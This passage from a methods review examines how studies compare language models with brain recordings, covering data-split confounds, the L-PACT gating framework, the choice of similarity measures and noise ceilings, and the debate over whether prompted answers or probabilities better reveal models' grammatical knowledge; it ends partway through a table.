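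GPT-2 XL adds significantly to the explained variance in only a small share of voxels, but this is also weak evidence that it adds nothing in the others. In the larger Pereira experiment, when Feghhi and colleagues picked the best combination of features for each voxel, adding GPT-2 XL to position, length and word vectors raised the explained variance from 2.85% to 3.62%. A paired test on 384 sentences has an expected t-value of at most about √(384 × 0.0077)/2, or 0.86, for a gain of this size. It would detect the gain in roughly one voxel in five, and in fewer after correction for testing thousands of voxels.

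The problem with the Pereira data goes beyond GPT-2 XL. Position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained and over 80% of what a set of syntactic features explained. Kauf and colleagues had earlier used this dataset to argue that word meaning contributes more than syntax to the match between models and brains. Hadidi and colleagues consider the dataset poorly suited to that question because simpler features overlap so heavily with both meaning and syntax.

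### Why untrained models scored well

The case against the untrained models is stronger. Position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the variance that untrained GPT-2 XL explained in each dataset, and the untrained model added nothing significant in any voxel, electrode or region.

Feghhi and colleagues also explain how an untrained network can encode these features. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's position in the text. Before training, these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences at the same position in different passages get similar activations. The network encodes length because each layer applies a function that turns inputs averaging zero into outputs with a positive average. Each token therefore contributes a small positive amount, and longer sentences get larger totals when the researchers sum over their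 tokens.

This explanation depends partly on summing the tokens, whereas Schrimpf and colleagues used the last token. However, Hadidi and colleagues also tried the last token and the average for the untrained model, and reported results from whichever method worked best. Under contiguous splits, the untrained scores are therefore no evidence that the architecture is brain-like in any deeper sense.

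The same reasoning applies to a claim about learning. Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, found that models could predict brain responses well after training on about as much language as a child encounters. They also found that a model's fit to the brain rose as it got better at predicting words. Hadidi and colleagues list this study among those that used shuffled splits, and point out that OASM matched a fully trained GPT-2 XL on such splits although it hadn't learned from any text. High scores from shuffled splits therefore can't show that a model learns as children do.

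### Comparisons between models

Schrimpf and colleagues found that models from the GPT-2 family predicted brain activity better than other types of model. GPT-2 models are unidirectional, so each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, whereas activations in bidirectional models such as BERT depend on the whole text.

Pooling strongly affected the comparison between unidirectional and bidirectional models on the Pereira data, even with contiguous splits. When Hadidi and colleagues used the last token, 51.1% of the pairwise comparisons significantly favoured the unidirectional model, compared with fewer than 10% when they used the average, the sum or each model's best method. The last token of every sentence was a full stop. In a unidirectional model, that is the only token whose activations can reflect the entire sentence, so training may lead it to hold a kind of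 summary. In a bidirectional model, every token's activations can reflect the entire sentence, so the last one doesn't need to hold a summary. This may explain why using the last token put bidirectional models at a disadvantage.

With contiguous splits and each model's best pooling method, the correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores was not significant on any dataset among the 34 models that take context into account. It was significant only when the analysis included word-vector models such as GloVe, which predict both words and brain responses poorly. With shuffled splits, the correlation among the 34 models was significant in 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and pooling method.

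Leaving out the word-vector models is a defensible analytic choice, because two extreme points can produce a correlation even if the other 34 show none. Low power is unlikely to explain the missing correlation. With 34 independent models, a one-sided test would detect a true correlation of 0.44 about 84% of the time. The real models are not fully independent, because many belong to the same families, and overfitting may have lowered the brain scores of the larger ones, which tend to predict words better. Even so, a correlation as strong as the original one should have appeared on at least one of the three datasets.

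The agreement between datasets had the same weakness. With contiguous splits and no word-vector models, a model's score on one dataset significantly predicted its score on another in only 1 of 9 cases. Small differences between language models' scores on these recordings do not seem to carry over to different people and texts.

### The critics' own choices

Hadidi and colleagues picked each model's best layer using the test data, as Schrimpf and colleagues had done, so the models' scores are somewhat inflated by chance. They tried to give the simple features the same advantage. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so they tested 48 settings for how quickly similarity fades with time in OASM and picked the best one, also using the test data. Feghhi and colleagues did much the same with 50 settings.

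Trying as many settings as layers does not guarantee that both selections benefit equally from chance, because neighbouring settings may give more similar scores than neighbouring layers do. Hadidi and colleagues provide a better safeguard by repeating the selection on validation data separate from the test data, and they report nearly identical results.

Other choices could favour the simple features. The regressions are fitted to few sentences, so one that uses 1,600 activations is more likely to overfit than one that uses a few numbers for position and length. This could make GPT-2 XL look less useful than it is. The analyses also cover only areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonwords, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that position and word rate may predict responses unusually well in those areas.

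Schrimpf and colleagues also made an error that mattered less. When they ran the Pereira sentences through the models, they included other passages on the same topic as context, although each participant had seen the passages in a random order. They acknowledge the mistake on the page that accompanies their code and report that scores with the correct context correlate very closely with the original ones. This check does not address how they divided the data.

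### How far the criticism reaches

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so. But among 28 studies of language and the brain that used other datasets, they found just one with shuffled splits. They also note that many researchers control for simple features. Controls for position are rarer, though Antonello, Vaidya and Huth had already noticed a signal tied to position in the first 100 seconds of stories and removed that part from their test data.

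Evidence from other datasets tends to support a link between next-word prediction and brain scores. Hadidi and colleagues describe the results as mixed but leaning positive, and say that studies with larger samples and longer, more natural stories often find the correlation. Some of these other datasets contain far more data per person than the three from 2021, which would make it easier to detect what context adds beyond single words.

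Antonello and Huth (2024) argue in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that a correlation between prediction and brain scores can also arise without the brain predicting words. A model has to discover many features of language to learn to predict words, and those features may be useful for almost any language task. The brain could use similar features for other purposes, so the model could fit brain data even if the brain does not constantly predict the next word.

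Other researchers have looked for alignment that simple explanations can't account for. Merlin and Toneva (2024), in *Language Models and Brains Align Due to More than Next-Word Prediction*, altered language models to separate the effects of predicting the next word and of information about single words from everything else. They found improvements in brain alignment that neither fully explained. Parra's 2026 study of similarity measures, described earlier, found that only models trained on human language corresponded with brain activity. This counts against length and position as a complete explanation, because a network can encode them without learning a human language.

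### A rule that no model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a much stricter standard than a brain score. The framework, called L-PACT, requires a result to pass four tests, or gates:

- The model's activations must predict held-out brain data better than a baseline of nuisance features and better than the best of several severe controls. These controls include random features, the model's own activations shifted in time, and activations for text with its tokens in a different order.
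- The model's pattern of similarity to different parts of the brain must match the pattern that those parts have with one another, again better than any control does.
- Removing one kind of information from the activations, such as surprisal, must harm the prediction of matching brain responses more than the prediction of others.
- The result must come close enough to the level of agreement between repeated brain recordings.

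A result must also hold across participants and recording sessions. A model must meet every requirement to pass.

Jia applied the rule to six models, the largest of which was Qwen3-1.7B, and three datasets: Brain Treebank, Podcast ECoG and MEG-MASC. The first two come from electrodes in or on the brain, and the third from MEG. None of the 146 final cases passed, and none passed even one of the four gates. Looser rules would have produced many positive results from the same analyses:

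| Looser rule | Positive results | Passed the L-PACT gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with brain data above zero | 35 of 138 | 0 |
| Better than the nuisance baseline | 196 of 414 | 0 |
| Similarity to the brain's own pattern above zero | 1,224 of 2,304 | 0 |
| Lower score after removing information | 2,710 of 4,320 | 0 |
| At least 25% of the noise ceiling, before controls | 809 of 2,304 | 0 |

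Jia interprets the results as showing that controls explain the apparent matches between models and brains, but for the most part there was little match to explain. Of the 138 comparisons scored by correlation, 103 had a correlation of zero or below. In the analyses for the third gate, the models' average score before any information was removed was 0.021 on Brain Treebank, almost exactly zero on MEG-MASC and −0.014 on Podcast ECoG. The 1,224 positive similarities amount to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

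The 196 comparisons in which a model beat the nuisance baseline are less impressive for the same reason. A model scoring −0.05 beats a baseline scoring −0.15, although neither predicts anything. The count is also uncertain, because another table in the supplement gives 243 for what appears to be the same rule.

The final results also rested on little data. MEG-MASC supplied 378 of the 414 predictive comparisons and 134 of the 146 final cases. After Jia applied all the requirements for complete data, each dataset had only one independent unit left for estimating uncertainty in the model results. The published confidence intervals therefore have zero width (for example, −0.016 to −0.016). Jia says these intervals show limited coverage rather than precision. L-PACT also requires a minimum number of units for a result to count as replicated, so it is unclear whether any result could have passed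 with only one.

Comparing a model with the best of several controls puts the model at a disadvantage, much as choosing its best layer gives it an advantage. Jia used eight kinds of severe control for the predictive gate. If a model and eight controls were equally good, with independent noise of the same size, the model would score highest one time in nine. If it were better than every control by one standard deviation of that noise, it would still score highest only 36% of the time. Jia also tried a milder rule that compares the model with the average of the three best controls. Under that rule, 25 of the 414 predictive comparisons passed, but none of those 25 passed the full set of gates.

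Requiring several gates lowers the chance of success further. If a true effect had an 80% chance of passing each of four independent gates, its chance of passing all four would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

It would need about a 95% chance at each gate to have an 80% chance overall. The gates are unlikely to be independent, because a strong effect in clean data should help with all of them, and the overall chance would then be higher than 41%.

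This arithmetic shows that a single failure under L-PACT is weak evidence against a real effect, but it doesn't explain why all 146 cases failed. If each gate had detected true effects 80% of the time, many cases should have passed at least the first one. Either these models had no detectable relationship with these recordings, or the first gate's sensitivity was far below 80%.

Jia included several positive controls to show that the method can detect a real relationship, but they don't settle whether it can. A simulated signal passed all four gates, with a correlation of 0.987 between predicted and simulated responses. Real brain scores are much lower, so this result is little evidence that the gates would detect a realistic signal. A more relevant control replaced the language model with a brain recording and compared it with another recording. On Brain Treebank, repeated recordings passed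 the gates for similarity patterns and reliability, but Jia did not apply the gates for prediction and removed information. On Podcast ECoG, one person's brain failed to match another's in all nine summaries of the similarity test. If a human brain can't pass on this dataset, a language model's failure there is very little evidence about the model.

Jia describes the rule as deliberately conservative, accepts that severe controls may remove real language-related information, and does not claim that language models in general fail to align with brains. The re-analysis by Hadidi and colleagues is more informative as a negative result because GPT-2 XL clearly predicted brain responses on the Pereira and Fedorenko data under contiguous splits, so there was a real effect for position, word rate and word meaning to account for.

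## The choice of similarity measure

The re-analyses of the 2021 study changed the data split, the pooling and the control features, but still scored each model by how well a regression predicted brain responses. Other studies compare the distances between sentences, or the overall shape of two sets of activations. The same model can get very different scores from these measures because each captures a different kind of similarity.

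### Four formulas

Let X be a table of model activations with one row per sentence and one column per feature. Let Y be the matching table of brain responses, with one column per voxel. Each column has its average subtracted, so it averages zero. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries.

| Measure | Formula | Changes to the model's features that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|
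| Linear predictivity | Correlation of y with Xw in test data, averaged over voxels, where w minimises ‖y − Xw‖² in training data | Rotating, stretching or mixing them in any reversible linear way |
| RSA | Correlation between the model's and the brain's distances, over all pairs of sentences | Rotating or reflecting them, or multiplying them all by the same number |
| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖) | The same as for RSA |
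| Procrustes distance | Smallest ‖X − YR‖ over all rotations and reflections R, after scaling X and Y so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1 | The same as for RSA |

Linear predictivity is an encoding model's score before dividing by a noise ceiling. CKA sums the squared covariances between every feature and every voxel, then scales the sum to lie between 0 and 1. Procrustes distance runs from 0 for identical shapes to √2 (about 1.41) for shapes with nothing in common. If one table has fewer columns, the researcher can add columns of zeros to match the other.

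The table describes the simplest version of each measure. Many brain studies use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, so stretching a feature can change the score. The entry for RSA assumes ordinary (Euclidean) distances, but many studies use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two activation patterns. With correlation distance, adding the same vector to every pattern can change the result. If the researcher compares the distances by rank (Spearman) correlation, any change that keeps the distances in the same order does not affect the score.

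Some of the measures are closely related. The neuroscientist Alex Williams points out in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that RSA and CKA become formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step.

### Four sentences, several answers

Suppose four sentences cover every combination of two properties, x and y, each of which is either +1 or −1. For example, x might be the topic and y whether the sentence contains a negation. The model represents each sentence as (10x, y), and the brain responds only to y.

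| Sentences that differ in | Distance in the model | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| y only (2 pairs) | 2 | 2 |
| x only (2 pairs) | 20 | 0 |
| Both (2 pairs) | 20.1 | 2 |

A regression can predict the brain response perfectly by giving the first feature a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1. However, the distances between sentences in the model barely match those in the brain. Two sentences that differ only in topic are far apart in the model but identical in the brain, while two that differ only in negation are close together in the model but as far apart as possible in the brain. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances is about −0.50. The Spearman correlation is 0, because ranking makes the step from 20 to 20.1 count as much as the step from 2 to 20.

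The scores also depend on how strongly the model stores the topic. The last column below shows the scores if it stores (x, y) instead.

| Measure | Model stores (10x, y) | Model stores (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, Pearson | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0 | 0.50 |
| CKA | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance | 1.34 | 0.77 |

All of these scores are correct. Linear predictivity is perfect because the model contains everything the brain responds to. The other scores are poor because 99% of the model's variance comes from differences in sentence topic, which the brain ignores. Prediction also works only from model to brain, because the topic can't be recovered from the brain response.

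The last column matters in practice because researchers often divide each feature by its standard deviation before the analysis. Here that step turns (10x, y) into (x, y) and changes the RSA score from −0.50 to 0.50. A reader who saw only one of those scores would not know that its sign depended on this step.

Prediction-based and distance-based measures can also disagree outside toy examples. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical analysis, concludes that high linear similarity does not guarantee high RSA similarity, even between networks that have learned to solve hard tasks. It also shows that near-perfect CKA does guarantee a good Procrustes match.

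The standard CKA formula also becomes unreliable when there are more features than sentences, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns. This is common with brain data. For two tables of independent random numbers with n rows and p columns each, the formula's expected value is roughly p / (p + n). With 100 sentences and 1,600 features on each side, two unrelated tables would score about 0.94. A corrected ("unbiased") version exists, so readers need to know which version a study used.

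### High RSA scores from a single pixel

Three studies, all using vision models, have tested how far such measures can be trusted. The simplest, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), showed that two systems can classify objects in quite different ways and still get a high RSA score. The same group's longer preprint, *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), describes the study designs.

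The researchers trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained another on the same photographs, each with one added pixel whose location indicated the category. They chose the ten locations so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in the first network. The second network classified images perfectly when the pixel was present but performed near chance when it was absent, so it had learned to rely only on the pixel.

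On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. When the pixel locations had no relation to the first network's distances, the score was much lower. Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque visual cortex, using a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural images did.

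One could object that the researchers built the coincidence in by copying one system's distances into the other's images, but they reply that natural categories can have a similar effect. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane, in shape, colour and texture. A system that uses only shape and one that uses only texture could therefore produce similar distances.

Something similar may happen with language models. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared language models' representations of scene descriptions with fMRI responses to the scenes. As a control, it replaced the models with counts of the tokens in each description. The counts matched much the same brain areas as the full models, and their alignment correlated at 0.78 with that of the models' first layers. That correlation is expected, because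 the first layer has done little to combine words. The similarity in brain areas is more informative because it suggests that much of the match comes from which words occur rather than how they fit together.

### Can flexible fitting find the right model?

Linear predictivity has the opposite weakness. A regression can give more weight to whichever features improve the prediction, so very different models can get similar scores. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, found that training vision networks raised the explainable variance they accounted for by 57%, and that fitting their features to the brain data then improved the alignment by another 124%.

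Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan measured the downside of this flexibility in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, the study from the first section. They checked whether the model that generated a set of artificial odd-one-out judgements would also fit them best. They allowed a linear transformation of each of the 20 vision models' features, and the winner was the model that best predicted judgements about new images. They made the artificial judgements as variable as those of real people, who agree with the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time.

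Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations for each amount of data. Guessing would pick the right model 5% of the time. The right model ranked first in less than 20% of simulations with a few thousand judgements, less than half with 100,000, and less than 80% with 4.2 million.

The errors were systematic. One model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often matched the data best even when another model had generated them. Giving every model the same number of features didn't help. The method also couldn't reliably identify a broader type of model. It identified the right kind of training 73.7% of the time, and it distinguished convolutional networks from transformers, two common designs, 70.3% of the time. The models it failed to recognise were often those whose distances the fitting had changed most.

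Restricting the transformation made it easier to find the right model but lowered prediction accuracy. A researcher who picks the analysis with the highest accuracy will therefore tend to pick the one worst at telling models apart. With the most flexible fit to the real human data, several models came close to the noise ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others.

Avitan and Golan also describe simulations by Han and colleagues that compared the measures directly. Whenever the true network was among the candidates, CKA ranked it highest, while regression found most, but not all, of the true networks. The simulations used noise-free network activations, so both measures would probably do worse on real recordings.

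These percentages don't apply to brain scores. Brain data consist of many continuous responses instead of single choices, and Avitan and Golan say their results can't show how severe the problem is for such data. The simulations also leave out a difficulty of real studies, where the true model, the brain itself, is never among the candidates.

### One region compared with all the others

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) looked for a stricter test that works with any of these measures. They compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. They chose each model's best layer using about 1,000 videos and scored it on another 102, which avoids the selection problem described earlier.

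Very different models got similar scores. The researchers called a model equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval, and for most brain regions they found several such models. This rule is loose because the interval reflects differences between the ten people. Every model was scored on the same ten people, so a paired comparison might have shown differences between some of the models.

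Höfling and colleagues' new test uses the relations between brain regions. Activity in one person's primary visual cortex (V1) predicts activity in another person's V1 well, in neighbouring regions less well, and in distant regions worse still. This gives each region a profile of scores across the 19 visual regions in the study. A model that resembles V1 should have a similar profile, so the test correlates each model's profile with the one from human brains.

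The human profiles were very consistent across people, and every model fell short of them. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest overall scores under both RSA and linear predictivity, but their profiles matched those of most regions poorly. In most regions, few models did well on both the ordinary score and the profile. A model that predicts higher regions as well as it predicts V1 may be useful for prediction, but it's unlikely to work the way V1 does.

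The same test could in principle separate language models with similar brain scores, but only if language regions have profiles as distinct and stable as those of the visual system, which this study cannot establish.

### Dividing by different noise ceilings

The claim that a model predicts the brain as well as possible also depends on the noise ceiling. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose comparing a model's match with a brain to the match between two brains. Höfling and colleagues' best models reached or passed this standard in almost every region under linear predictivity, but showed no similar sign of reaching a limit under RSA.

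A person's recording can be a weak standard because, unlike a model's activations, it contains noise. Suppose 20% of the variance in each of ten people's responses is a signal they all share and the rest is independent noise. Suppose also that a model's predictions correlate at 0.25 with the typical person's responses. The table shows four possible ceilings.

| Ceiling | Value | Model's score as a share of it |
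|---|---|---|
| One person with another person | 0.20 | 125% |
| One person with the average of the other nine | 0.37 | 67% |
| One person with the shared signal, free of noise | 0.45 | 56% |
| One person with the average of all ten | 0.53 | 47% |

The noise-free figure is the true ceiling. The average of all ten people gives too high a figure because it includes each person's noise. The model is the same in every row, but depending on the row chosen, a paper could report that the model exceeds the ceiling or reaches less than half of it.

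Inconsistent labels make this harder to follow. Höfling and colleagues call the comparison with one other person the lower estimate and the comparison with the average of the others the upper estimate. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) calls the comparison with the average of the others the lower bound, and for the upper bound it uses an average that includes the person being compared. Two studies that both divide by a "lower" ceiling may therefore have divided by very different numbers.

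Within one region, dividing every model's score by the same ceiling can't change which model comes first, but comparisons between regions, datasets or measures can change because each has its own ceiling. This applies to Höfling and colleagues' profiles too, since they divided the score in each region by the lower estimate of its ceiling. They question how meaningful the resulting differences are when so much variance remains unexplained, and suggest that the higher ceiling may be a better target.

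Reporting a similarity score as a percentage of its ceiling can hide how little of the score is specific to brain data. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained language models to match fMRI responses to 627 sentences, as measured by CKA, with a ceiling of about 0.54. Under the strongest training pressure, the score reached 0.38, or 70% of the ceiling. But the study also trained models to match shuffled or random targets, and real brain data raised the score above those controls by only 5–13% of the ceiling. The extra alignment also didn't improve the models' grammatical judgements.

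### Layer profiles across language models

Wu and Khosla (2026) provide the clearest recent comparison of measures for language models in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They compared 16 language models with one another, not with brains, using RSA, Procrustes and linear predictivity. They also built groups of sentences that share one property, such as meaning or syntactic form, and measured how well the models agreed within each group.

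The depth at which models agreed most depended on the similarity measure. Under RSA, agreement declined overall from early to late layers, both for every group of sentences and for a broad sample. Under Procrustes and linear predictivity, agreement rose through the middle layers for sentences with the same syntax and, less strongly, for the broad sample. A researcher could have concluded that models diverge as they process syntax by using only RSA, or that they converge by using only linear predictivity.

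The Procrustes result agreed with the linear predictivity result here, but with the RSA result in the four-sentence example. One possible reason is that Wu and Khosla fitted a mapping for both Procrustes and linear predictivity and then scored its predictions by correlation, while RSA involves no fitting. How researchers apply a measure may matter as much as which measure they choose.

Other findings held under all three measures. Wu and Khosla gave one model a sentence such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and the other model "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". This change in logic lowered the RSA score from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, or reversing the order of two sentences, made little difference. The logical change had the largest effect at every depth and under every measure, so this conclusion is much safer than the one about layers.

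The results also varied within RSA. Wu and Khosla's score was about 0.53 when they counted all pairs of sentences, but fell to about 0.10 when they counted only pairs that were close neighbours in at least one of the models. The models agreed on which sentences were broadly alike but much less on the finer differences between similar sentences. Wu and Khosla also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that after correcting for model width and layer selection, the tendency of larger models to become more alike largely disappeared for overall similarity but persisted for close neighbours.

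### Direct tests on brain-language data

The few studies that apply several measures to language models and brains have mostly found that the measures agree. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 models from three families on two fMRI datasets, with 8 and 19 participants, using ridge regression, RSA and Procrustes. Larger models matched the brain better in all 18 combinations of family, dataset and measure. In the best cases, the correct word was among the ten closest candidates about 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing and about 6% for an older kind of word vector.

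Even when the measures agree, the same problem in the data could affect all of them. Li and colleagues estimated the brain response to each word by smoothing the signal over several seconds, so words close together in a story had similar responses. Nearby words also tend to be about the same topic, which could raise the score under any of the three measures. This wouldn't explain why larger models did better unless they also captured topics better.

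*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reports a similar check. Its main analysis uses linear predictivity to test whether training models to follow instructions makes them more brain-like. The paper repeats this analysis using RSA and CKA for the Gemma and LLaMA-2 models and describes the results as consistent.

Evidence about layers is less settled. Li and colleagues found that deeper layers matched the brain better in every model. Parra used unbiased CKA with a single model, OPT-2.7B, and found that the pattern across layers depended on positional information. Without it, the match for most participants fell to between 0.25 and 0.37 around layers 20 to 25, then briefly recovered. With it, the match mostly rose with depth and peaked between about 0.61 and 0.87 in the final layers. Gromov–Wasserstein distance also showed a poorer match inside the network when positional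 information was missing. Here, including or omitting positional information, a confound in the earlier re-analyses, changed the pattern more clearly than the choice of measure did.

### One measure for the question, or several?

Some researchers argue that the scientific question should determine the measure. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) argues that different research goals impose different limits on how flexible the mapping between model and brain should be. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) follows this advice by using RSA, because it aims to compare models with one another rather than to predict brain activity as accurately as possible.

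Williams argues that no single number can capture how similar a model is to a brain, so neuroscientists should report several measures. *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?* also calls for a more pluralistic approach, arguing that the field adopted predictive accuracy without settling what makes a model good.

The four-sentence example supports the view that the question should come first. The model there does contain everything the brain responds to, but a rule that every claim must hold under RSA would reject that claim. However, a researcher can easily choose the question after seeing the scores, writing about information if regression gives the high score and about geometry if RSA does. Stating a reason for the measure protects against this only if the researcher settled on that reason before seeing the results.

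Reporting several measures makes that kind of choice visible, but counting how many agree is a poor test. RSA and CKA are so closely related that their agreement adds little. Agreement between RSA and regression is more informative because the two can easily diverge, though the same confound can still affect both.

The similarity measures needed to support a claim depend on its wording. Linear predictivity is enough for the claim that a model's features predict brain activity, but the stronger claim that models and brains represent language in similar ways should also hold under a measure of geometry, such as RSA. A claim about which layer is most brain-like should hold under several measures or be stated with the measure it depends on, because layer profiles change easily with the measure.

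Researchers can also test a measure before relying on it, and Avitan and Golan recommend doing so with simulations like theirs, using realistic noise and the actual set of candidate models. For a brain-language study, this would mean generating artificial brain recordings from each language model and checking whether the planned measure identifies the model that produced them. If it can't, a small lead for one model in the real data is weak evidence that this model is more like the brain.

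## Grammaticality judgements: asking the model or reading its probabilities

The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion of a behavioural study. In 2023 and 2024, two teams tested language models' grammar using the same materials and two models in common. One team asked the models whether sentences were correct and concluded that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The other compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences and concluded that the models generalise much as people do.

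### Two teams, one set of sentences

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The sentences covered eight constructions: plural attraction (a distracting noun near the verb), anaphora (pronouns that refer back), centre embedding (clauses nested inside clauses), comparatives, intrusive resumption (a superfluous pronoun), negative polarity items (words such as "ever"), adjective order, and adverb order. Each construction had five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences. They asked about each sentence ten times, which gave 800 answers per model.

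| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69.0% | 51.0% |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 94.7% | 83.5% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the other two because half of the sentences were grammatical. All three models answered "yes" too often, but they did so more often for grammatical sentences than for ungrammatical ones.

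Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, ten people for each construction. They did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones. The speakers were also more consistent, especially on ungrammatical sentences. Each model judged each sentence ten times, and on average 1.84 of those ten answers differed from its more common answer.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote a counterpart to each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then checked whether davinci2 and davinci3 gave the grammatical version the higher probability. Both models always or almost always did so on every construction except centre embedding, where people had also done badly (47.1% correct). The more a model's probabilities favoured a sentence over its counterpart,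 the more people had accepted it. The difference in surprisal correlated with the acceptance rate at −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

Those correlations are weaker evidence of fine-grained agreement than they look. Grammatical sentences mostly have lower surprisal and higher acceptance rates than their ungrammatical counterparts, so the data tend to form two clusters. These clusters can produce a strong correlation even if the model's probabilities are unrelated to people's preferences within each cluster. Separate correlations for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would show how much agreement remains.

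### One pair, both ways

Dentella and colleagues classed "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical. Swapping the adverbs gives the grammatical "Gary perhaps still drives to work". Suppose that a model, asked whether each sentence is grammatical, would answer yes with a probability of 0.80 for the grammatical one and 0.70 for the ungrammatical one. Suppose also that their total surprisals are 40 and 45 bits, respectively.

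- If the researcher asks about each sentence and takes the likelier answer, the model says yes twice and scores 50%.
- If the researcher compares the two probabilities of "yes", the grammatical sentence wins, 0.80 to 0.70, and the model scores 100%.
- If the researcher compares the probabilities of the sentences themselves, the grammatical one is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable, and the model again scores 100%.

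The first two methods use the same question and output, so they differ only in the scoring rule. A general tendency to say yes distorts the first score but cancels out of the second.

Human judgements are less clear-cut here than the label suggests. Hu and colleagues point out that 43% of participants accepted sentences like the one about Gary. Some participants also accepted every anaphora sentence, perhaps because they use "themselves" as a singular pronoun. Dentella and colleagues treated these answers mostly as lapses or limited variation between speakers, but they may reflect real differences in people's grammars. A model that gave the same answers would be scored as wrong.

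### Is a prompted answer the right counterpart of a human judgement?

The case against human-like grammar runs as follows:

1. People who have learned a rule can reliably reject sentences that break it.
2. A model that has learned the rule as people do should therefore reject them too when asked.
3. The models accepted most of the ungrammatical sentences and often changed their answers.
4. So the models have not learned the rules as people do.

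Hu and colleagues argue that a model that knows a grammatical rule won't necessarily answer a question about it correctly, because the question also tests whether the model knows what "grammatically correct" means. A model trained on text that never contained the word "grammatical" could have learned every rule and still fail. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues more broadly that researchers need to justify applying a human standard to a model before they treat failure as incompetence.

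Dentella and colleagues anticipated this objection. They note that the models' interfaces display warnings when a request can't be carried out, and that none appeared. This is weak evidence, since a model can answer fluently without doing the task properly. They also argue, more convincingly, that if critics can dismiss any test a model fails as unsuitable for models, nobody could ever show that models lack human-like language. But the claim that models have human-like language is still testable by comparing probabilities, because models can fail that test too, as they did on centre embedding.

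The format of the question explains part of the result. People had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the participants, the bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2, but davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, so the format does not explain their low accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

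Dentella and her co-authors objected to how Hu's team had coded some of those answers. One model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and the coders counted the final "C" as the answer "correct". Dentella's team also noted that their sentences had been online before Hu's team tested the newer models, so the sentences might have been in those models' training data.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already compared the two methods on other sentences. They tested six models, including davinci2 and davinci3, on 735 grammatical contrasts. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best accuracy. Asking about one sentence at a time made the comparison uneven, because the probability method still compared sentences in pairs. Hu and Levy also gave the models both sentences and asked which was better.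 Accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance, but it was still generally lower than with the probability method. Asking therefore seems to have made the task harder for these older models even when the prompt included both sentences.

### Does a pair make the task easier?

The case for human-like grammar rests on different premises:

1. A model's probabilities reflect what it has learned about the language.
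2. If two sentences differ only in grammaticality, a higher probability for the grammatical one shows that the model has learned the contrast.
3. The models nearly always gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.
4. So they have learned these contrasts, and the match with people's judgements shows that they generalise as people do.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that this holds people and models to different standards, because the participants judged each sentence alone while the models' scores came from comparing two. Leivada and colleagues therefore looked for a single surprisal cut-off that would separate all the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. These figures slightly favour the models, because the cut-off was chosen using the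 same sentences it was tested on.

| | Each sentence alone | Matched pairs |
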